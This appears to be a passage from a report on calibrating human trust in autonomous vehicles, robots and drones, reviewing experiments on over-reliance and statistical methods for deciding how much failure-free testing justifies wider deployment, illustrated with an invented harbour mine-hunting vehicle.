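| Operator | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Dives | Correct answers |
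|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original operator | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 10 | 84 |
| Trusts every label | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 80 |
| Is warier about every label | 38 | 7 | 52.5% | 35% | 55 | 82 |
| Has learned where the vehicle fails | 76 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 20 | 92 |

The most trusting operator gets the worst result. The wary operator has half the original operator's over-reliance rate but orders 45 more dives and gets two fewer answers right. The operator who has learned where the vehicle fails does much better than the others, despite accepting fewer labels than the original operator. An experiment on familiarity can therefore show more trust, better-placed trust or better joint performance without showing the other two.

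An operator can have a high over-reliance rate and still be using good judgement. Suppose the vehicle labels 99% of objects correctly in clear water and divers identify 90% correctly. An operator who cannot tell the vehicle's good labels from its bad ones should accept them all. The over-reliance rate is then 100%, because every mistake the vehicle makes gets past the operator. To judge whether the operator was right to rely on the vehicle, researchers also need to know how well the alternative would have worked.

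The rate is also hard to measure for a good system, because it depends only on the wrong outputs. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%, and a vehicle that is right 99% of the time would have to label about 2,000 objects to make 20 mistakes. Researchers can collect more errors by planting them, as Hartzler and colleagues did when they mixed poor suggestions with good ones in a task with simulated drones. But people who encounter an error every few minutes may be more alert than operators who encounter one a month.

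### Experience with a machine that often fails

Trust can rise with experience even when the machine keeps making mistakes. For *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (2007), Freedy, De Visser and colleagues had 12 people aged 18 to 25 control a simulated armed ground robot that had to clear a route by shooting six attackers. The robot could aim and fire by itself, but the operator could take over, for example by driving it closer to an enemy. After about an hour and a half of training, each person completed five missions with the robot at each of three levels of competence.

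The worst version of the robot nearly always missed unless the operator stepped in. Yet its average trust rating rose from 58 in the first mission with it to 78 in the fifth, while ratings for the better versions stayed near 85 and 90. Missions with the worst version also became quicker and less demanding. Freedy and colleagues suggest that operators had learned to expect the robot's mistakes, and in that sense trusted it to make them. De Visser and colleagues report the same pattern from a related study in 2006.

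When researchers asked whether the robot would kill more enemies in the next minute, operators answered correctly about 85% of the time for the two better versions but only about 60% for the worst, where random guessing would be right half the time. Their higher trust might have been better placed if they had learned when the robot would miss, but they may instead have become more confident that they could rescue it when it failed. The faster missions show that the person and the robot worked better together, which could happen even if the person still couldn't predict the robot.

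To identify misplaced trust, Freedy and colleagues proposed comparing how often an operator overrides the robot with how much harm its mistakes are likely to do. For each mission, they multiply the probability of failure, *P*, by its cost, *C*, to get the expected loss. They add up the losses and divide by the number of overrides, *K*:

relative expected loss = (*P*₁*C*₁ + *P*₂*C*₂ + … + *P*ₙ*C*ₙ) / *K*

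Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of failing in each of ten missions, and each failure wastes eight minutes. The total expected loss is 40 minutes. An operator who overrides the robot twice has a score of 20, which suggests too much trust, while one who overrides it 40 times has a score of 1, which suggests too little. The formula gives no score for an operator who never intervenes, because that would mean dividing by zero.

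Freedy and colleagues tried the idea on one person, whose missions fell into three clusters. In one, the person rarely intervened although the expected loss was high. In another, the person intervened often although the expected loss was low. In the third, the rate of intervention roughly matched the expected loss. The researchers did no statistical analysis. They suggest using an expert's pattern of intervention as the standard for trainees, which would work only if the expert's trust was well placed.

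First impressions can also last. In the 2007 experiment, people who started with the worst version of the robot later took manual control of the better versions more than people who had started with a better one. Hartzler and colleagues found a similar effect in a study where 28 people directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies. The system suggested flight paths, and their quality switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones throughout the mission.

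The advice to involve operators from the first prototypes onwards has a drawback, because they may remember a prototype's faults after the engineers have fixed them. Developers could reduce this risk by showing operators what has changed and letting them retry the tasks the prototype failed.

In the tornado experiment, people who checked the suggestions accepted good ones more often than poor ones. But their trust ratings were not clearly related to how many survivors they found or supplies they delivered. They checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, so trust may have made little difference to the results. An operator with time to check only one suggestion in five would have to rely on trust much more.

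Experience with an autonomous system may change beginners' trust more than experts'. Ortiz and Fiorella studied novice and experienced fire teams, which are small infantry units, and found that teamwork improved in both when the team included an unmanned system. Trust in unmanned systems rose among the novices but did not change significantly among the experienced soldiers, even though their teamwork also improved.

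### Following a robot that has just failed

People in an emergency may even ignore a failure they watched minutes earlier. In an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one.

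While each participant sat in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a doorway with exit signs above it, but all 26 people followed the robot.

Only 13 people were in the group that had seen the robot fail, so this result does not show that everyone would follow it. Even if one in five people would refuse, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow. Following the robot was not necessarily a mistake either, since it was pointing to an exit.

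The researchers' smaller follow-up studies, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, are stronger evidence of over-reliance. Participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

The participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that people might have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Many were university students, who may be unusually trusting of technology.

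By contrast, the institute notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. A developer who had tested only in simulation might have expected people to abandon a faulty robot in a fire. Tests of trust can therefore have a simulation-to-reality gap too, because time pressure and apparent danger may change how people respond to the same failure.

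### Drivers who practise and drivers who are warned

In one driving-simulator experiment, 42 people first learned how an automated car handled several situations, such as roadworks and a missing lane marking. Half used a capable version, and half used one that handed back control more often. Then another car suddenly cut in front of them. Both versions would always avoid a collision, but 30 of the 42 drivers took over.

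What drivers said they had expected often did not match what they did. Fifteen of the 17 who said they had expected the car to handle the situation intervened, and 10 of the 25 who said they had expected to take control did not. The researchers asked only after each event, so what happened may have influenced the answers. In the final test, 8 of the 21 people who had practised with the capable version did not intervene, compared with 4 of the 21 who had practised with the other version. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the versions, but a study with groups this small could miss a moderate effect.

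Drivers on real roads have much longer to become familiar with their cars. Dikmen and Burns (2017), in *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed Tesla drivers about Autopilot, which assists with driving, and Summon, which can move the car with nobody in the driver's seat. Trust in both features increased over time, regardless of the drivers' experience, and people who used the features more often trusted them more. These results do not show that using the features made trust more accurate. Drivers who trust a feature are more likely to keep using it, and those who gave it up may not have answered the survey.

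Successes in easy conditions may make a driver less attentive in harder ones. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a van while its driver watched. The driver later admitted that he could have reacted sooner, but said the car had slowed down correctly a thousand times before. Those successes were useful evidence about the traffic in which they happened, but they may have included few situations like the one that caused the crash.

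A simulator could let drivers experience failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training* (2022), Miller proposes training one group of drivers only in routine situations and another in both routine and extreme ones, such as ice and near-collisions. The training would also show the system reacting to nonexistent hazards and missing real ones. About a month later, both groups would drive in familiar and new situations.

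This design is well suited to testing whether familiarity improves judgement, because researchers would compare drivers' stated trust with their behaviour and check whether the lessons carry over to unfamiliar conditions. Miller expects the extreme training to produce better-calibrated trust and better driving, but he published the proposal without results.

Another approach is to tell people about a system's limits. Kraus (2019) argues in *The more you know* that drivers need to learn about an automated car's shortcomings both before they use it and while they drive. But knowledge alone may not be enough, since other research on partly automated cars has found that people who correctly understand what the automation can do don't always use it properly.

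An experiment with drones offers clearer evidence that information can help. De Visser and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in which people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically. All the drones were always right in one version, but one was right only 70% of the time in the other. Only some participants received information about the drones' accuracy, but everyone could accept a drone's answer or check the image first.

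Without information about the fault, participants did not trust the faulty drone significantly less than the perfect ones, even after working with all four. Those who knew about the fault trusted that drone much less, checked its answers more often and gave more correct answers overall. But their distrust spread to the perfect drones, which they trusted less and checked more than did people whose drones were all perfect. De Visser and colleagues report that people did best when they received both such information and training with example scenarios.

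Such clear information may not be available for a new system. Walliser and colleagues knew exactly how often each drone was right because they had programmed it. A developer may know how the harbour vehicle performs in ordinary silt but have little idea about silt stirred up by a ferry. It is also easier to remember that drone number one is faulty than to recognise mid-dive that the water has become too murky.

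### The Army's field exercises and virtual terrain

The US Army has studied trust during live exercises and in a virtual copy of them. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned battles with current equipment and with robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems, handled the equipment and heard explanations of failures |
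| Virtual exercise | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a four-legged armed robot |
| Field exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles with simulated munitions over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used new sensors, weapons and communications together |
| Live firing | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or fired an armed robot |

For the virtual exercise, engineers copied the terrain, controllers and systems from the live exercises. They also included mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in earlier events. In the simulator, researchers can show every soldier the same drone failure, which in the field might happen only once, to whoever was using the drone. They can then change the drone's degree of autonomy and repeat the test. Because the terrain is the same, they can also check whether soldiers behave in the simulator as they did outdoors.

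The field exercise could show when trust changes. Some of its 18 soldiers trained with an armed drone and completed questionnaires before and after the training, after small-unit missions and after larger ones. Researchers spent a month with the troops and used microphones and body cameras to record their conversations and actions. If a soldier's rating fell after the first mission, the recordings might show whether the drone had failed, the controls had been confusing, or the mission had gone badly for other reasons.

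At the live-firing event, the researchers tried to test directly whether soldiers' trust follows performance. They divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. These breakdowns may show how soldiers respond to real failures, but they make the planned comparison harder to interpret.

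Mezzacappa and colleagues published their account before they finished analysing the data, so they did not report whether experience changed the soldiers' trust. The weak questionnaire could make any such change hard to interpret. The virtual exercise may prove the most informative of the six events, because the researchers also measured the soldiers' performance and how much they relied on the equipment.

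### NATO's harbour wargame

Mansfield and colleagues describe a simulation wargame, designed by NATO researchers, in which players decide whether to reopen a harbour. In the scenario, a terrorist group has been acting suspiciously nearby, and autonomous underwater vehicles must survey the area. The closure harms the economy and could disrupt a peacekeeping operation, so players have reason to be quick as well as careful.

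The players complete a survey about their trust in autonomous systems before they learn the aims of the event. They then study the scenario and the vehicles' limits. In the first run, called the baseline, linked simulators model the vehicles' movement, sensors and data processing without human intervention. The players see the results and say whether they trust them enough to reopen the harbour.

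Next, the players look through more than 60 ideas for future technologies that might improve the survey. They choose three and discuss the benefits and drawbacks of each. The simulators repeat the mission with these technologies, and the players again answer the question about reopening. They then repeat the whole process so they can apply what they learned.

Mansfield and colleagues suggest that organisers could also use the baseline run to bring teams to a similar level of trust. Organisers could show results in which the vehicles perform badly to a team that seems too trusting, and very successful results to a sceptical team. The aim is to correct the players' biases before they consider the new technologies.

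The prototype trial in June 2021 had one team of two players, a specialist in autonomous systems and a relative newcomer. It used fewer technologies and less detailed simulations than the researchers planned for the full game. Observers and players found the structure clear, and the shared online display helped both players contribute. The trial could show whether the game was workable, but one team is too few to show whether it improves trust.

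The trial also exposed a fault in the survey. The team had to rate its trust with a single whole number, and the two players could not always agree on one. Averaging their answers would not have solved the problem, because if the specialist chose 3 out of 10 and the newcomer chose 9, a team score of 6 would describe neither of them. Mansfield and colleagues suggest letting players answer separately in future.

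A larger trial would also need to check whether the players' decisions were right. Trust might rise after the second run because the new technologies produced better data, because the players understood the game better, or because they had grown used to trusting the vehicles. The organisers control the simulation, so they could decide beforehand whether the harbour contains mines. They could then count how often teams reopen a mined harbour and how often they keep a safe one closed. Each team makes only three decisions, so the trial would need many teams.

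### What the experiments measured

The experiments with results differ in which of the three outcomes they cover.

| Evidence | Amount of trust or reliance | Whether it was well placed | Joint performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedy and colleagues | Trust in the worst robot rose | Tested informally with one person | Missions with the worst robot became faster |
| Robinette and colleagues | All 26 people followed the robot | Seeing it fail made no difference | No measurement |
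| Hartzler and colleagues | Trust was lower after a poor start | People accepted good suggestions more often than poor ones | No clear relationship with trust |
| Walliser and colleagues | Informed people trusted the faulty drone less | Informed people checked the faulty drone most, but checked good ones too much | Informed people gave more correct answers |
| 42 simulator drivers | 30 took over | All 30 interventions were unnecessary | No measurement |
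| Dikmen and Burns | Trust rose over time | Survey answers cannot show this | Survey answers cannot show this |

Only the study by Walliser and colleagues links improved trust to improved performance, and the improvement came from information rather than familiarity alone. Long-term evidence is even weaker, because only one of these studies, the Tesla survey, covered extended everyday use, and it relied on drivers' own accounts.

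### Calibration or manipulation?

NATO's idea of showing different results to different teams could help them understand the vehicle, or it could mislead them. Suppose the vehicle fails in 30% of missions in murky water. Organisers could show a trusting team one of these failures and explain how murky the water was and how often such failures occur, which would give the team accurate information it had lacked. If organisers instead altered the simulation so that the vehicle failed in 60% of these missions, the team would go from overestimating the vehicle's reliability to underestimating it.

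Genuine results can also mislead if organisers select them without saying so. Viewers who see a film of one clean run, for example, may think a car is reliable when it usually fails. Mansfield and colleagues do not say whether organisers would alter results, select them or explain the selection to the players.

Selecting examples is not dishonest in itself. Flight instructors make pilots practise emergencies far more often than they occur because pilots need the practice, and the pilots know that the exercises are not a sample of ordinary flights. Miller's proposed training for drivers would work the same way. Wargame organisers could tell players that they would see unusually bad results and explain why, but players who know the purpose may adjust their answers to please the organisers.

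Deciding which team needs correcting is harder. A team may have good reason to score low on a trust survey, for example if one of its divers has worked in the harbour for years and knows that its silt hides objects from sonar. Treating that diver's doubts as bias would discard useful evidence. For technologies that do not yet exist, organisers also have no performance record against which to judge anyone's trust.

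Organisers may also prefer to see trust rise. A navy that has paid for a fleet of vehicles has more reason to reassure sceptics than to make enthusiasts more cautious. De Visser and colleagues call lowering excessive trust "dampening" and raising deficient trust "repair", and they note that recent reviews found neither consistently effective. A navy that used only repair could say it was calibrating trust when it was only trying to increase it.

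Even honest examples might change how much people trust the vehicle without helping them judge when to trust it. A trusting team that sees several failures could become like the wary operator in the table, who rejects good labels along with bad ones. To avoid this, organisers could show every team the same successes and failures, with the conditions and the failure rate for each. They could then ask each team to predict how the vehicle would perform on dives the team had not seen, some in clear water and some in silt. If the examples had worked, a team that had been too trusting would lower its predictions for silt and barely change those for clear water.

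## How much evidence justifies the next stage?

An autonomous system that has never failed in testing may still have a high failure rate, especially if it has had few chances to fail. Statisticians can calculate how high the rate could be and how long the system is likely to keep working, but these estimates are valid only if the next stage resembles the tests.

### What a run of successes rules out

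Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its missions, and the missions are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers often rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

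Once *n* is more than about 30, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The CubeSat team ran eight hardware tests before launch. Even eight perfect results would not have ruled out a controller failure rate of nearly a third in such tests.

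The 95% means that testers who used this procedure on many systems would set the limit too low for at most one in 20. It is not the chance that the rate is below 31%, because that chance also depends on what the testers knew about the system beforehand, which the formula does not include.

### What 3,000 simulated successes leave open

A team could run 3,000 simulated missions overnight and report a failure rate below 0.1%, but more runs cannot reveal failures caused by a condition the simulator omits. Suppose the simulator leaves out the silt that ferries stir up on one real mission in 20, and the harbour vehicle fails on half of those missions. Its real failure rate is then at least 2.5%, 25 times the reported limit.

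Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheaper computers let engineers simulate far more tests than they could afford 20 years earlier. With so many tests, the main doubts are whether the simulator is accurate and whether the software correctly marks each run as a success or failure.

A sum in slides by Strigini (2025) shows how much such doubts matter. Imagine that engineers calculate a one in ten million chance of an accident per mission, but are only 90% confident in the argument behind that figure. If the argument is wrong, the chance could be one in a hundred. The overall chance is

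90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt, so the engineers would gain almost nothing by improving the first figure to one in a billion. They would do better to look for mistakes in the argument, for example by testing the real vehicle in places that the programmers did not choose.

### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for tests without failure to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

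That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles. If the death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the vehicles at least match the human rate. The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

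Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that in January 2023 the robotaxi company passed a million miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. That was less than 0.4% of the 275 million miles without a death needed to rule out a fatality rate above the human average. Even 100 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above three per 100 million, nearly three times the human average.

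A company that operates in only a few cities would also need a different benchmark. The national average of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate. A robotaxi could therefore have a death rate below that average and still be more dangerous than the drivers around it.

Some safety requirements are far too strict to verify by testing. American and European rules for civil aircraft allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that software developers followed good practice, rather than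 asking for statistical proof that the software meets this target.

Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not guarantee such reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, they see three honest options: use it with limited confidence, do not use it, or set a lower target for its early period of use. Setting a lower target is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they think officials should present it as one.

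### How far past success extends into the future

A navy that has to approve next month's dives needs to know how likely the vehicle is to get through the month, and may not need the failure rate to several decimal places. According to a well-known result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

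The result uses Bayesian inference, in which an assessor first describes how plausible each possible failure rate is (the prior) and then updates this description as evidence arrives. Here the prior is flat, so every rate is equally plausible at the start. If the system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). After *t* hours without a failure, each rate's plausibility is therefore proportional to e^(−λ*t*), which makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. Multiplying by *t* makes the total equal 1. The chance of surviving *s* more hours is e^(−λ*s*) at each rate, so the average over all rates is

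∫₀^∞ *t* e^(−λ*t*) e^(−λ*s*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

If the next step is as long as past experience (*s* = *t*), the chance of completing it without a failure is 50%. If it is a tenth as long, the chance is 1/1.1, or 91%. A vehicle that has run for 100 hours without failing therefore has a 91% chance of running another ten hours without failing.

A cautious navy might take many such steps, each a tenth of the experience so far. Going from 100 hours to 200 would take a little over seven steps, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is 50%, the same as for one long step. Small steps give the navy more opportunities to examine the vehicle's performance, although they do not make the vehicle more reliable. If the navy is adding vehicles as it goes, a fault is also likely to appear while few of them are in the water.

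The flat prior is a strange starting point for a carefully designed system. It makes a rate of 0 to 1 failures per hour no more plausible than a rate of 1,000 to 1,001. Because the rate has no upper limit, almost all the weight falls on terrible systems, which implies that before the first test the vehicle has no chance of running for even a minute without a failure. The prior also gives no special weight to the possibility that the system has no dangerous faults.

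Changing the prior changes the answer. *Herleitung einer Berechnung von Littlewood und Strigini*, a German derivation of the calculation, gives a more general formula for a system that has not failed:

chance of surviving *s* more hours = ((*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *s*))^*a*

The flat prior corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* = ½ instead raises the 50% to 71%. Increasing *b* acts like adding hours of flawless operation before the test. If engineers counted their simulations as 900 such hours and kept *a* = 1, the chance of going from 100 hours to 200 would rise to 91%, with no more testing of the vehicle.

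### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ignoring all earlier evidence is also unrealistic. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher raises this objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

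Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors include earlier evidence without inventing a complete prior. They make only the claims about the prior that they can defend, then work out the conclusion for the least favourable prior consistent with those claims. Any other consistent prior would give a result at least as good.

Bishop and colleagues give an example based on the road calculation. Before any driving, the assessors are 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at least 100 times lower than the target. They then need only about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars meet the target.

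The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the cars are only slightly worse than the target, since much worse cars would probably cause a death sooner. Cars at the target rate have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while cars 100 times safer have about a 99% chance. Driving that far without a death is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the cars are very safe. This raises the odds that they are very safe from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or from 90% to about 95%.

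Someone still has to justify the 90%, and careful development is not always enough to do that. Two projects that spent heavily on development and checking still had serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the control system for Europe's Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Building confidence from limited early operation

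Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to decide how quickly to expand a fleet, an approach they call "confidence bootstrapping". A little confidence justifies a little operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that experience justifies more. Assessors first state how confident they are that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap, such as an accident or a near miss. They then calculate how much further operation they can allow.

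| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation with a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the experience so far |
| 82% | As much again |
| 92% | 5 times the experience so far |
| 95% | 100 times the experience so far |

The calculation assumes that any fault that exists is of the most worrying kind, rare enough to have escaped notice so far but common enough to threaten the next period. A fault that affects half of all missions would almost certainly have appeared already, and one that affects one mission in a million is unlikely to appear soon. In the last row of the table, the assessors were 95% confident before the system had run, so operating experience has contributed almost nothing.

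Bishop and colleagues call the permitted amount of further operation the "confidence horizon". A growing fleet uses it up faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92% initial confidence, this supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A regulator could therefore ask a company to slow its production until the fleet has more operating experience.

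The method is best suited to machines with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a self-driving crane in a factory. Such a machine might have a separate safety monitor so simple that engineers could reasonably hope it has no faults. They couldn't reasonably hope that of a learned controller for a car on public roads. For complex systems, assessors can instead say how confident they are that the failure rate is below some small limit. But if they set that limit at one in 1,000, the calculation will never support a lower rate, even after a billion trips without a failure. They need other evidence to justify a lower limit.

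The method also provides no way to proceed after a mishap, which destroys all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong. Later it becomes a problem, because even a good car will have an accident if it drives far enough. A car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million miles still has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million.

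### What happens when the software changes

Every calculation so far assumes that the software stays the same. Developers of autonomous cars update their software often, as the X-62A team did, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no record of its own.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that engineers can keep a system's old record after a change if they can show convincingly that the change has not made the system less safe. Counting the earlier version's experience as the new version's would then err only on the side of caution. But it is hard to show that a change is safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it could do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time. With a neural network, retraining to correct one response can alter others that were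 already right.

Performance growth curves instead make use of the changes. The Department of Defense advises testers to choose measures such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, plot them over time as the software improves, and fit a curve. The curve can help them estimate when the system will be good enough and can show early that a project is falling behind.

Littlewood and Strigini fitted a reliability growth model to failures in a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and repairs, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The testers had run the program for nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable.

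Rapid improvement in the first month of testing is a poor guide to the second year, because common faults tend to appear first. Once engineers have removed them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The Department warns that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. A harbour team could get an encouraging curve just because the water clears as autumn turns to winter. Most models also assume that every repair works. A growth curve is useful for deciding what to work on next month, but the decision at a gate should depend on tests of the version that will go through it.

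### What happens when the conditions change

The same software can fail at different rates in different environments. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no way to convert results from one environment to another. Bishop and colleagues add that a single test car cannot visit all the places where the future fleet will drive.

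A large total can hide how little testing has taken place in one condition. The harbour vehicle might complete 3,000 dives without a failure, only 60 of them in silt. Its failure rate over that mix of dives is probably below 0.1%, but in silt it could be as high as 4.9%. If half the dives in the next port are in silt, the vehicle could fail on more than 2% of its dives there. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, avoids this problem by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation.

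Testers can do this only if their records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. They propose recording each decision with the software version and a narrow set of conditions, such as a junction with traffic lights on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice.

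If the log recorded only a total of four errors, an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had missed no dangers or four. Salako and Muhammad found that even when assessors try to use such incomplete records cautiously, they can make dangerously optimistic claims. The harbour log should record the two kinds of error separately, because labelling a mine as a rock could sink a ship, while the opposite mistake wastes a diver's morning.

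Some results are also hard to classify. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Testers have to reconstruct what the car would have done, usually in a simulator. The same problem arises when an operator calls the harbour vehicle back as a ferry approaches. Counting every recall as a failure would make the vehicle look worse than it is, but ignoring recalls would remove the most dangerous moments from its record.

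### Trials that are not independent

Ten dives in the same place on the same afternoon count as fewer than ten separate tests, because they share the same tide, light and seabed. If the vehicle makes 300 dives over 30 days, and the day's conditions largely decide whether it succeeds, it has had closer to 30 tests than 300. The highest failure rate not ruled out is then about 9.5%, rather than 1%. Repeating a simulation with the same inputs adds even less evidence, because a fixed neural network will give the same answers.

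Salako and Muhammad accept that the independence of a monitor's successive decisions is "only approximate, at best", and recommend checking how much the conclusions depend on assuming it. Bishop and colleagues think the approximation is tolerable if mishaps are rare. Their view is more convincing for separate car journeys than for the decisions a car makes each second, and it doesn't address the bias from an unrepresentative set of journeys.

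Sparrow and colleagues note that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. A hundred copies of the harbour vehicle would collect experience a hundred times as fast as one, but if one cannot recognise a type of mine, the others probably can't either. The navy should therefore send early copies to different harbours, where they will meet different conditions, and avoid relying on all of them for the same search.

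### People exposed while the evidence accumulates

Some of this evidence comes from putting people at risk. Over 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as average human drivers would be expected to kill about three people and would have only a 5% chance of killing nobody. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have about a 66% chance of killing someone in the first ten million miles. Road testing can therefore expose a very dangerous system fairly quickly, but people may die before it does.

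Bishop and colleagues deal with this by limiting the fleet's growth so that the risk stays at an agreed level during each period, but the risks add up over time. A navy that began with 50% confidence that its vehicle had no dangerous faults could eventually face almost a 50% chance of a mishap, however slowly it expanded its fleet. The calculation also does not distinguish between passengers who chose to ride in an experimental car and pedestrians who did not agree to the risk.

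Developers can reduce this risk by testing with trained safety drivers, at low speeds or with runtime assurance. These protections make the next stage easier to justify, but the results then apply only to the protected system, so developers need separate evidence before removing the protections. Refusing to go ahead can also lead to deaths if the people who would otherwise do the job make more mistakes than the machine.

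### A gate for the harbour vehicle

The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems for one task at a time, much as instructors certify human operators, and withholding certification where there is too little evidence. A navy could apply the same principle to operating conditions. The harbour vehicle would have to pass the gate below before it could leave the empty harbour and search a busy one. The figures are invented and continue the earlier example, in which divers find 85% of mines on sand, 75% on mud and 80% among debris.

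Finding mines and avoiding ships need different kinds of evidence. Even a good vehicle will miss some mines, so the navy should count the misses and compare them with the divers'. Nobody would accept regular collisions, so to assess collision risk the navy can use the calculations for systems that have not failed.

For sand, one option is to require the vehicle to find all 19 dummy mines in a test. A vehicle no better than the divers would pass less than 5% of the time. But a vehicle that finds 95% of mines, as this one is supposed to, would fail about 62% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer. If the vehicle must find at least 56 of 60 dummy mines, one that only matches the divers would pass about 4% of the time, and one that finds 95% would pass about 82% of the time.

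The same reasoning gives a test for mud. The vehicle now searches mud in narrower lanes, and the simulator predicts that it will find 90%. To pass, it must find at least 35 of 40. In the test for ships, small crewed boats cross the vehicle's path 300 times, from different directions and at different speeds, and the vehicle must never come closer to them than the agreed distance.

As in the earlier demonstration, the team freezes the software and an outsider places the mines. The outsider also spreads the trials over at least 20 days with different tides and weather, and boats accompany the vehicle throughout.

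| Condition | Evidence required | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sand | At least 56 of 60 mines found | 58 found | The vehicle searches |
| Soft mud, narrow lanes | At least 35 of 40 mines found | 33 found | Divers search |
| Debris | A design that the simulator predicts will beat the divers, then a live test | Predicted to find 60%, against the divers' 80% | Divers search |
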